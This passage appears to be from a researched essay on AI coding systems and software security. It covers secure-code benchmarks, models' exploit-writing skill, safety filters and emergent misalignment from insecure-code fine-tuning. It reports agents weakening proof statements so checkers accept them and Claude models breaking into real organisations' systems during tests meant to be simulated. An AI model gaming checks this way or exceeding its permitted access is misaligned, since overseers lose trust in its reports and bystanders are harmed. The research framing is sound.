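The reply is also true for local defects, but it hardly matters there, because the only attacker involved is "any input". A single statement about crashes was enough for 239 programs. The xv6 proof describes its attacker in almost as little detail. A user may run any program in the kernel's sandbox, a restricted area, and the program can't corrupt the kernel or change any file it wasn't given access to.

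Proofs of secrecy still need a limited model of the attacker. To prove that one process can't learn another's data, someone has to list everything a process can observe, and Spectre showed how easily such a list can miss something. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems don't cover leaks of this kind. The list serves as the model of the attacker, and writing it requires far more knowledge of processors than of people.

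Even when a proof only moves the attacker model into the specification, the move is useful. A specification is usually much shorter than the program, so a specialist can check it without reading all the code, and other projects can reuse it.

### Who can write the specification?

People wrote or approved the specifications in the most careful of these projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing theirs, and their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as their paper. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues let agents build proofs for parts of a compression library over 1,595 sessions, but made the decisions about models and specifications themselves. This is practical for a kernel or a compression library, which many people use and which changes slowly. It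 is less practical for a company that adds a feature every week, because it would need a human threat modeller every week.

A standard lets thousands of projects use one specialist's work. It can require code to use parameterised queries or refuse internal addresses. But it can't supply rules specific to one project, such as a hospital's rule that nurses may see only the records of patients from the past 90 days, or establish which attacks matter to that project. According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers may leave a real bug unfixed because it falls outside their project's threat model.

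The remaining candidate is a second AI system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that this is risky. In one test, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used data store, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions were almost always grammatical but matched the real code only about 46 percent of the time. In another study, 89.5 percent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the originals.

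Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. For example, it might prove that "no logged-out administrator can read the file" in a system where logged-out users are never administrators. The checker would accept the proof even if every logged-out user could read the file.

Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in this work, and some other evidence is more encouraging. A summary on ScienceToStartup reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in a benchmark, or 81.3 percent by a stricter measure. But a benchmark problem describes what the program should do, and many companies have never written down who may see which information.

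AI systems can guess some unwritten rules. Carlini and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably tell what code was meant to do from what it did. It treated a way around a login page as a bug, although no crash or error revealed it. Nearly every login page has the same purpose, so its rule is easy to guess. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for bugs that no crash or error reveals, and finds that the simplest worked best. A second AI system would probably also warn about the link preview, since server-side request forgery is in the public catalogues, but it would have no way to guess the 90-day rule.

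### When attackers adapt

If somebody else supplies the attacker model, the coder, whether a person or an AI system, can know very little about attackers. Some evidence suggests this would work for AI coders. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to put secure library functions in the prompt, because models tend to use whatever approach the prompt or library offers.

This division of labour works well against attackers who get better at the same attacks. An attacker can try a billion strings against a parameterised query without injecting any SQL. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make attacks tedious to weaken, because AI models get through tedious steps quickly, and defences that impose hard barriers to stay useful. A specialist who learns of a new attack can also update a shared library once, instead of retraining every coder.

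Leaving the modelling of attackers to a specialist who gives coders rules works less well against attackers who look for something the specification left out. The specialist may not hear about a new feature until somebody has attacked it, and a coder who knows only the rule may not notice that it doesn't cover the feature. Suppose a company's coders know that link previews must refuse internal addresses, and a year later one of them writes a feature that imports a profile picture from any web address. She doesn't apply the rule because it mentions only link previews. She might have applied it if she had known that internal servers trust any request from the company's own machines. But a coder who knows that this is the reason for the rule has begun to model what an attacker wants.

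## What AI coding systems do when security is not mentioned

Most people who ask an AI system for a program describe what it should do and say nothing about attackers. This leaves the handling of untrusted input, secrets and access to the system, much as it was left to the Bonn students whose task did not mention secure storage. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on security-relevant tasks and found that about 40 percent of the programs it wrote were vulnerable.

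### 150 vulnerabilities, 450 tasks

In the most thorough recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues gave 450 tasks to six coding agents, which are language models that can read files, write code and run programs without a person's help at each step.

The tasks were based on 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that five security experts recreated from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks. In the smallest, the agent filled in the functions that had contained the flaw, typically about 94 lines. In the next, it rewrote whole files, and in the largest, it rebuilt much or all of the program's source, typically about 2,500 lines.

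The specifications asked only for functionality. An AI model drafted them without seeing the official fix. A second agent, which had seen the fix, then rewrote any sentence that revealed it or that required the programmer to repeat the flaw. The experts checked the result.

Two hidden sets of tests graded each program. One set checked that the program worked, and the other attacked it while it was running. To confirm that the security tests measured behaviour, the researchers pasted the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when a program runs. They dropped any task where the vulnerable code then passed the security tests.

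Each agent had one attempt per task, at its highest reasoning setting and without internet access.

| Agent | Works | Works and resists the attack | Share of working programs that resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
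| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only two tasks, 113 to 111. Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of Fable 5's attempts. Wu and colleagues don't say how many, but only 40 of its programs failed the functional tests, so refusals can explain at most 40 failures. If they explain all 40, and Fable 5 would have secured those tasks at its usual rate, its score would rise to 27.6 percent. Even if it would have secured all of them, its score would be 34 percent.

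Every task is built around a place where human programmers had already made a mistake, and among the public vulnerabilities the researchers favoured those with large fixes in large programs. The figures therefore do not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable, and the benchmark cannot show whether people would do better. However, the security tests look for only one known flaw per task, so a program that passes may have others.

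Larger tasks did not produce less secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol secured 20.0 percent of the smallest tasks and 30.7 percent of the largest. One possible reason is that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to restore the original code, including its flaw. The experts read 120 failed attempts and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the published program from memory. Fable 5's results by language fit this explanation. It secured 34 percent of the Java tasks, which were based on company code it had probably never seen, and about 22 percent of the rest. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on Java than on the rest, so memory can't fully explain the results.

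The agents also succeeded on different tasks. Of the 450 tasks, 19 were secured by all six agents, 198 by at least one, and 252 by none. A second model reviewing the first one's code would therefore probably catch some of its flaws.

### Which flaws the agents avoided

The table combines the results of all six agents.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Works and resists the attack |
|---|---|---|
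| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (rebuilding objects from received data) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues see a divide here between local defects and policy defects. One memory-safety task came from libheif, a library for reading images. The agents had to write code that follows references from one image to another, and five of the six made it stop when the list of references was empty, a check that the original code lacked. There is no mention of an attack in Qwen3.8-Max's record of its work, and it seems to have added the check because that is how careful programmers write such a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the check, and malformed images crashed its program.

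An information-exposure task came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One of its settings is the password for a signing key. All six agents labelled this setting like the settings around it, so syft printed the password in reports that its users publish. No agent mentioned that the setting was a password. Fable 5 ran the finished program and cited the new settings in the report as evidence that it worked.

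The researchers conclude that agents "secure code as a side effect of writing it well", not by anticipating how people will use and attack it. That seems right for libheif and syft, but it is too strong as a general rule. In another task, Fable 5 had to run a system command that included text from users. It passed the command as a list of separate pieces, which keeps the system from treating the users' text as further commands. This may only have been a habit from its training, but Fable 5 explained without prompting that it was doing this to prevent injection attacks.

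The flaws behind the two lowest percentages are clearly hard for these agents, but the exact rates are imprecise because they rest on only seven request forgery flaws and eight information exposure flaws. Six agents each attempted three tasks per flaw, making 126 attempts on request forgery, of which three succeeded, and 144 on information exposure, of which one did. These attempts are far from independent, because the agents kept meeting the same flaws. Even if agents could reliably prevent three in ten information leaks in general, a random sample of eight leaks would contain none of those about 6 percent of the time.

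The divide is also less clear within the categories. Agents avoided code injection, in which a program runs a user's text as code, only 4.9 percent of the time, although it is a local defect. They avoided SQL injection 19.4 percent of the time and missing ownership checks, like the one in the payslip service, 19.8 percent of the time. If unstated policies were the main obstacle, agents should have avoided the payslip flaw much less often than SQL injection, which has a standard remedy. Perhaps agents can often guess that a record is meant only for its owner.

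### One sentence about security

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence names no flaw and describes no attacker, so GPT-5.6 Sol already had the information it needed to secure about 97 more tasks but had not used it. Security was not competing with functionality either, because the share of its programs that worked fell by only 1.5 points. Human developers responded in much the same way to a request for secure storage, but the request was not enough in either case. About 47 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs still failed the security tests.

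Request forgery and information exposure remained among the categories where agents did worst. The researchers think this is because a reminder does not make an agent consider which data to withhold or which destinations to refuse. But the specifications don't state those rules, so an agent may fail because nobody told it the policy.

#### The rule nobody wrote down

One of the request-forgery tasks came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server. A user can supply the address of a model's description, and the server fetches the description. Addresses that begin with `file://` refer to files on the server's own disk. The specification required the agents to support these addresses and to follow any links on the disk, but it did not define which files were off limits. All six agents let the server read any file, so a user could obtain the system's list of accounts. The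 official fix allows only files inside the folder for models.

The agents could not have known that this folder was the limit, and some owners may keep models elsewhere. They also could not ask, as a human programmer could have, because the researchers had disabled their tools for interacting with people. Still, hardly any owner would want a stranger to read the list of accounts. A programmer who had such a stranger in mind would have noticed that a rule was missing, and could at least have refused access to the obviously dangerous files.

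The rule in the syft task was easier to guess, since almost no software should publish passwords. But the wording of the task may have made the flaw more likely. According to the specification, this group of settings appears in the reports, so an agent that took it literally would have printed both settings in the group. The official fix hides both, which apparently leaves the group empty.

A better test would state the missing rule in half of the specifications, to show whether agents fail because they don't know the rule or because they lack the skill to follow it. It is easy to include too little or too much about security in a prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) is a benchmark for code that sets up servers and networks. When Lokesh Chauhan reproduced its published materials, he found that most of its prompts prescribed a security setting, contrary to the first version of the paper. A model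 can do well on such a prompt just by following instructions.

### The functionality-security gap

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether newer models write safer code by following seven families of models through three successive generations. They used CWEval, a public set of 119 tasks that each ask for a single function, again without mentioning security. Each of the 32 models answered every task 100 times, which gave 380,800 programs.

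Their main measure is the *functionality-security gap*:

Gap(k) = func@k − func-sec@k

Here func@k is the probability that at least one of k answers works, and func-sec@k is the probability that at least one both works and passes the security test. If p of the 100 answers to a task work, then for that task

func@k = 1 − C(100 − p, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For func-sec@k, p is replaced by b, the number of answers that are also secure. The researchers then average over all the tasks.

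Suppose 90 of the 100 answers work but only one of those is secure. For k = 1, the gap is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, which is the chance that a user who accepts the first answer gets code that works but is insecure. For k = 50, at least one answer is certain to work and the secure one has an even chance of being included, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The larger k shows whether a model can write a secure version at all.

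For k = 1, the gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that were also secure ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the newest generation. Every model family had narrowed its gap for at least one value of k, but none had closed it. Google's models improved over three generations even though their gap hardly changed. The share of their answers that worked rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much.

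GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* was about 0.64 (0.891 − 0.247), five times its gap on CWEval. The choice of tasks evidently matters more than the choice of model. CWEval's functions average only ten lines, and since the tasks are older than most of the models, some may have been in the training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has almost closed the gap on CWEval. In Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, 84.7 percent of its answers worked and 81.2 percent were also secure, a gap of 0.035.

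#### Log injection

Two flaws persisted in almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. One is *log injection*. Suppose a program writes each visitor's message into a log, one entry per line. A visitor sends a message that contains a line break followed by an invented entry, such as a successful login by the administrator, and whoever reads the log later cannot tell that the entry is false. To prevent this, the program only has to remove line breaks from the message.

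This is a local defect that can be fixed in one step without knowing the company's policies, yet models almost never fix it. They did much better on several flaws that are harder to fix, so the distinction between local and policy defects can't fully explain which flaws models avoid.

Programmers' habits may explain more. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 flaws from popular Java projects, and 59 of them were log injection. If programmers rarely remove line breaks from the input they log, a model that learns from their code will rarely do so either. Log injection's share may be inflated, though, because an automatic scanner proposed the flaws before experts confirmed them, and scanners find some kinds of flaw more easily than others.

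The influence of libraries supports the same conclusion. A program that verifies digitally signed messages should accept only the expected signing method. The models got this wrong in 73 percent of their working Go programs and 4 percent of their working Python programs. The attacker is the same in both languages, but the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted method before it reads the message.

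#### Why request forgery improved

Server-side request forgery became less common in every family on CWEval, which seems to contradict the results from LocalAI. The most likely explanation is the form of the tasks. In CWEval, a model sees one function and a comment describing its purpose. The comment probably implies which destinations are acceptable, whereas LocalAI's specification gave no indication of this. For example, if a comment said that a function fetches customers' pages from a shop's website, a model could infer that the function should contact no other site.

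CWEval has only one or two tasks for several kinds of flaw, so a model family may look better because it learned to solve a single task. The newer models may also have seen the tasks in training. None of these explanations requires models to have become better at thinking about attackers.

### Asking for the threats first

A GPT-5-based tool found most of the known flaws in two applications when asked directly what could go wrong, which suggests that coding agents' failures may not come from knowing too little about attacks. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on diagrams and descriptions of applications deliberately built with flaws for security training. The tool's threats covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, while Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool covered 39. In one application,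 the GPT-5 tool found a request forgery and a missing ownership check that Microsoft's tool missed.

The score counts only hits, so a tool could do well by listing many threats. An expert had to judge whether each threat matched a flaw. Of the 65 hits, 58 came from combining two runs on the larger application. With only a diagram of that application, the tool covered 46 of its 63 flaws. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications, but GPT-5 may still have recognised them from its training data.

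Comparisons with people are less favourable, though they involve older models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 AI-written threat models of two systems that use biometric login with the work of human novices and experts. The AI tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools did poorly overall and worst on the threats experts found. A program matched the threats by similarity of wording, so it may have missed some that the tools phrased differently. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats not on the list, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

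*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on threats to 5G phone networks, using the STRIDE categories. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on. Judging the results is also difficult. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that writes attack trees and uses other language models to score them. The paper warns that these models may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the trees.

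Models can name many standard attacks when asked, but the tests of coding agents suggest that they often fail to use this knowledge while writing code. Al Mamun and Uddin tested a system that, before any coding starts, prompts a model to describe how somebody might write the requested function insecurely. The system uses the answer to search MITRE's catalogue and gives the coding model the five most relevant weaknesses. In 89.1 percent of cases, these five included the weakness that CWEval was testing for, compared with 47.1 percent when the system searched with the task's own text.

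The system also writes tests and allows up to two repairs. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, it raised the share of answers that worked from 74.1 to 85.7 percent, and the share that were also secure from 53.6 to 79.7 percent. Sonnet 5.5 started with 81.2 percent of its answers both working and secure. A general instruction to write secure code, together with five weaknesses from the plain search, raised that share to 86.6 percent, and the full system raised it to 92.1 percent. Most of Sonnet's gain with the full system came from programs that had previously not worked.

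The model that imagined the insecure version only had to work out how the code could fail, much as Kelsey did with his designers, and not who would attack it or why. A catalogue entry on exposed secrets might have been enough to keep the password out of syft's reports, but an agent could not have learned from it which folder LocalAI was allowed to read.

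## Whether skill at coding brings skill at attack

A company that wants an AI system only to make code work might prefer one that can't attack anything. If attack skills come only from training on attacks, a developer could leave out that training and the company would lose nothing it needs. But if attack skills come with skill at coding, the best coding systems will also be capable attackers, even if their developers don't intend it.

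Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that skill at coding can bring skill at attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the company had not explicitly trained the model's security abilities. They attributed these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

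Coding skill would help an attacker find vulnerabilities. Suppose the shop's program with 100 prices sometimes crashes. A programmer repairing it reads the code, guesses which requests might cause the crash, runs the program to check, and finds that a request for price number −7 does. Someone looking for a vulnerability would take much the same steps, as Mythos Preview did when it was asked, in effect, to find a security flaw in a program.

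A language model that was "not explicitly trained" to attack software still learns from huge amounts of public text, which includes security bulletins, patches and accounts of old attacks. Mythos Preview's abilities may have required this material as well as skill at coding.

Other developers' models have similar abilities. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards such abilities as a byproduct of broader gains. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each before users received the update. But these developers may have trained their models on security tasks, so the results don't show that coding skill alone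 produced these abilities.

### Claude Opus 5

A model from July 2026 comes closer to an experiment. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company states that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. It compared Opus 5 with an older model, Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for security work at the time. Three of the tests were about flaws in programs:

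- **OSS-Fuzz.** The model gets a place where inputs enter an open-source program, with no hint about where a flaw might be. There are about 830 such places, in 228 projects, and all have inputs known to cause a crash. The score rises from 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error to 1 for control over what the program does next.
- **Firefox 147.** The model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser, and has to make the part that runs web pages' code copy a secret file. The browser's sandbox is off. There are 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each.
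- **ExploitBench.** The model gets a version of V8, the equivalent part of Chrome, with one of 41 known flaws, together with the patch that repairs it. V8's own defences stay on. A program checks for 16 abilities an attacker might gain, up to running any code he likes.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
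| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 on every measure, which is good evidence that a model can gain attack skills without deliberate training in them. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was worse at exploiting them. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 completed 131 of the 218 exploits on which it made any progress, or 60 percent. Mythos 5 completed 221 of 225, or 98 percent.

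The size of the gap is uncertain. If the two models were equally good at OSS-Fuzz exploits, 17 successes would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 13 about one time in 20. The Firefox result may depend on a few bugs. *Firefox 147*, a digest of the results for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4 percent without the two easiest bugs. Opus 5 may simply be less reliable at reaching those two bugs. ExploitBench is better evidence because each of its 41 flaws is a separate task, and the gap is smaller there.

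Anthropic also takes the Firefox scores for partial success as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws. But the model receives the crashes at the start, so the test provides little evidence of how well it can find them.

#### Did the missing training cause the gap?

SecurityWeek describes the gap as an intended result of Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes it partly to the lack of relevant training. This is possible, but Anthropic said much the same about training Mythos Preview, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. A model can evidently become good at writing exploits without being explicitly trained to.

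Model size is another possible cause. Opus 5 is faster than Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and costs half as much, so it is probably a smaller model. Smaller models may learn to find flaws before they can do the longer work of exploiting them.

The gap didn't last. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on all of them. Opus 5.5 had also improved at ordinary work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it level with Fable 5.1 on most work and describes a tester who used it to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. Coding and attack skills thus rose together again, although security training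 may have contributed to the rise.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tested Opus 5 in a different way and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. AISI builds small imitation company networks, then gives a model a starting point inside one and a goal, such as stealing certain data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such test, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

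Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar network with anti-virus software and some other basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial plant. Only Mythos Preview completed that one, in 3 of 10 attempts.

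These results don't show what security training adds, because the models also differ in size, general ability and probably much else about their training. AISI also tested early versions of Opus 5, whereas most of Anthropic's results are for the finished model. Ten attempts are too few to detect moderate differences, since a model with a 60 percent success rate would succeed in 8 or more of 10 attempts about 17 percent of the time.

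The results are also compatible with Anthropic's. AISI's networks contain weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Getting through these networks takes a long series of moderately difficult steps, while ExploitBench requires a few very difficult ones. Opus 5 could be behind at writing browser exploits and still be just as good at getting through a badly run network.

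AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small companies with weak security once it was inside their networks. It made no such judgement about well-defended ones. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and alarms were recorded but had no consequences. (Such tests can themselves go wrong. In four other cases, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.)

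### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The research organisation Epoch AI also separated the two skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

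The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had just offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

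People and other AI tools had already searched the code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. That is plausible, but one program isn't enough evidence, because skilled and unskilled searchers alike would find little in a program with almost no flaws left.

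ExploitBench shows the difference between the two skills more directly. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given. Mythos Preview gained complete control of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so with any under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

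In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was a strong coding model that could hardly write an exploit, although it was already good at finding flaws. By July, even a model without deliberate security training was writing exploits regularly.

The two skills also support each other, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent with Mythos and two other models, although the rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching. A model that can test whether the flaws it finds are real saves people much of the work of checking for false alarms.

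### Trying to remove the skill

Anthropic has also tried to limit attack skills directly. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, but it didn't describe them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, lists the results from the model's system card:

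| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks from hacking contests) | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox: partial exploits | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Opus 4.7 was therefore no worse at attack than its predecessor, and it made partial progress on Firefox twice as often. Anthropic also reported a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. The experiment may have worked, since coding improved while most cyber scores stayed the same, or it may have done very little. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of Opus 4.7 without the reduction and compare the two on coding, finding flaws and exploiting them. Only that comparison would show whether the reduction made the model worse at ordinary coding.

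#### What could a developer remove?

Some of the knowledge attackers use is basic programming knowledge. A model that couldn't predict what happens when a program writes past the end of an array would write worse C code and have trouble fixing a crash. Removing a model's ability to find flaws would therefore probably damage its ordinary coding.

Knowing how to turn a crash into control over a program looks easier to separate from skill at coding, because a programmer can add a missing bounds check without it. A model's developer could try to keep material that teaches it out of the training data, or train the model to forget it.

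However, a strong enough model may work out attack techniques it never read about. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, on an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for V8. Lee had discussed the same plan privately with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out although nothing public described the technique for that exploit. Deleting published accounts of attacks would not have removed this ability, and a coding agent with internet access could look up much of what the developer had deleted.

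Removing a model's knowledge of attacks might also make its code less secure. Al Mamun and Uddin's system improved code security by having a model describe how somebody might write a function insecurely, and a model that knew nothing about attacks could hardly do that.

#### Filters

Anthropic mostly relies on filters instead. On Opus 5, a first check examines the model's internal activity during every conversation, and a second model helps decide whether to block anything suspicious. The filters let anyone search source code for flaws, because developers need to. They block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users, because attackers often have no access to the source.

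Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and offers qualifying security professionals three levels of wider access. Anthropic also admits that it is still trying to reduce how often its filters block legitimate secure coding. A filter can hide a coding model's attack skills but doesn't remove them, so anyone who gets around the filter can use those skills.

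### How much of this requires a model of people?

Most of the flaws in these tests are memory errors, and a model can find those without knowing anything about people. As with the OpenBSD bug, it only has to consider what the program does with every possible input. The model is also working against software when it writes the exploits, since V8's defences follow fixed rules and a program checks whether the exploit works.

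Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, but the reasons they give do not imply that models do worse on other flaws. The most important software is written in languages that allow memory errors, and the easy ones are mostly gone, so the rest are a good test. A tool can confirm them automatically, and the researchers had experience with them.

Cheng and colleagues provide a counterexample. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and their flaws tend to be mistakes in the rules about who can withdraw what. In a simulation with 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. It had to find places where the rules allowed something their author surely didn't want. That requires some idea of the author's purpose but hardly any psychology, since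 anyone who writes such a contract wants to keep strangers from emptying it.

Attacks on networks involve people a little more, for example because people reuse passwords. But an attacker can exploit this habit with the simple rule of trying every password he finds on every machine. AISI's networks also had no staff for a model to deceive or avoid.

CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, requires a model to plan and carry out a long attack on a network with monitoring that responds to it and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security. On nine of its challenges, Mythos 5 succeeded 47.0 percent of the time, Opus 5 33.7 percent and Opus 4.8 24.4 percent. The rate of full Firefox exploits had risen sixfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but the success rate on these challenges rose by less than half. Skill at exploiting software evidently isn't the only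 thing that limits models in these scenarios.

The missing skill could be an understanding of the employees, but the attacks are also long, and a model can fail by losing track of its plan or choosing a dead end. Running the same challenges with and without the employees would help separate these causes. The evidence so far suggests that an AI system can be a dangerous attacker with very little understanding of people, at least against badly defended systems.

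### Finding flaws and avoiding them

Skill at finding flaws doesn't guarantee secure code. Mythos 5 found flaws in 80 percent of the OSS-Fuzz targets. Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards, but when nobody mentioned security, it wrote code that worked and resisted attack in only about a quarter of the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*'s tasks. GLM-5.3, which can write Firefox exploits, did slightly worse.

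These percentages aren't directly comparable. In the OSS-Fuzz test, any memory error counts, while in the coding benchmark a program has to avoid one particular flaw, which is often not a memory error. But even on memory errors, the coding agents succeeded only about a third of the time.

Part of the explanation is habit, since a single sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. To separate ability from habit, one could give each agent its own finished program in a new session and ask it to break in. If it finds the flaw, it could recognise the problem but wasn't in the habit of looking. If it doesn't, better habits alone probably won't help.

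A model's skill at writing secure code and its skill at attack need separate tests. A company that chooses a coding system because it is good at finding flaws may still get insecure code from it, and a developer who sees a model write insecure code can't assume that the model would be harmless in an attacker's hands.

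## What training on insecure code changes outside code

In 2025 researchers found that training a language model to write insecure code changed its behaviour well beyond the code it wrote, which suggests that security is not a purely technical matter for a language model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) review that study and add new experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They call the effect *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model is one that acts against what its developers and users want.

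### 6,000 insecure replies

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 new examples. Each example paired a coding request with a reply that consisted only of vulnerable code. The requests didn't mention security, and the replies didn't mention the flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply copies the file and then lets everybody on the computer read and change the copy.

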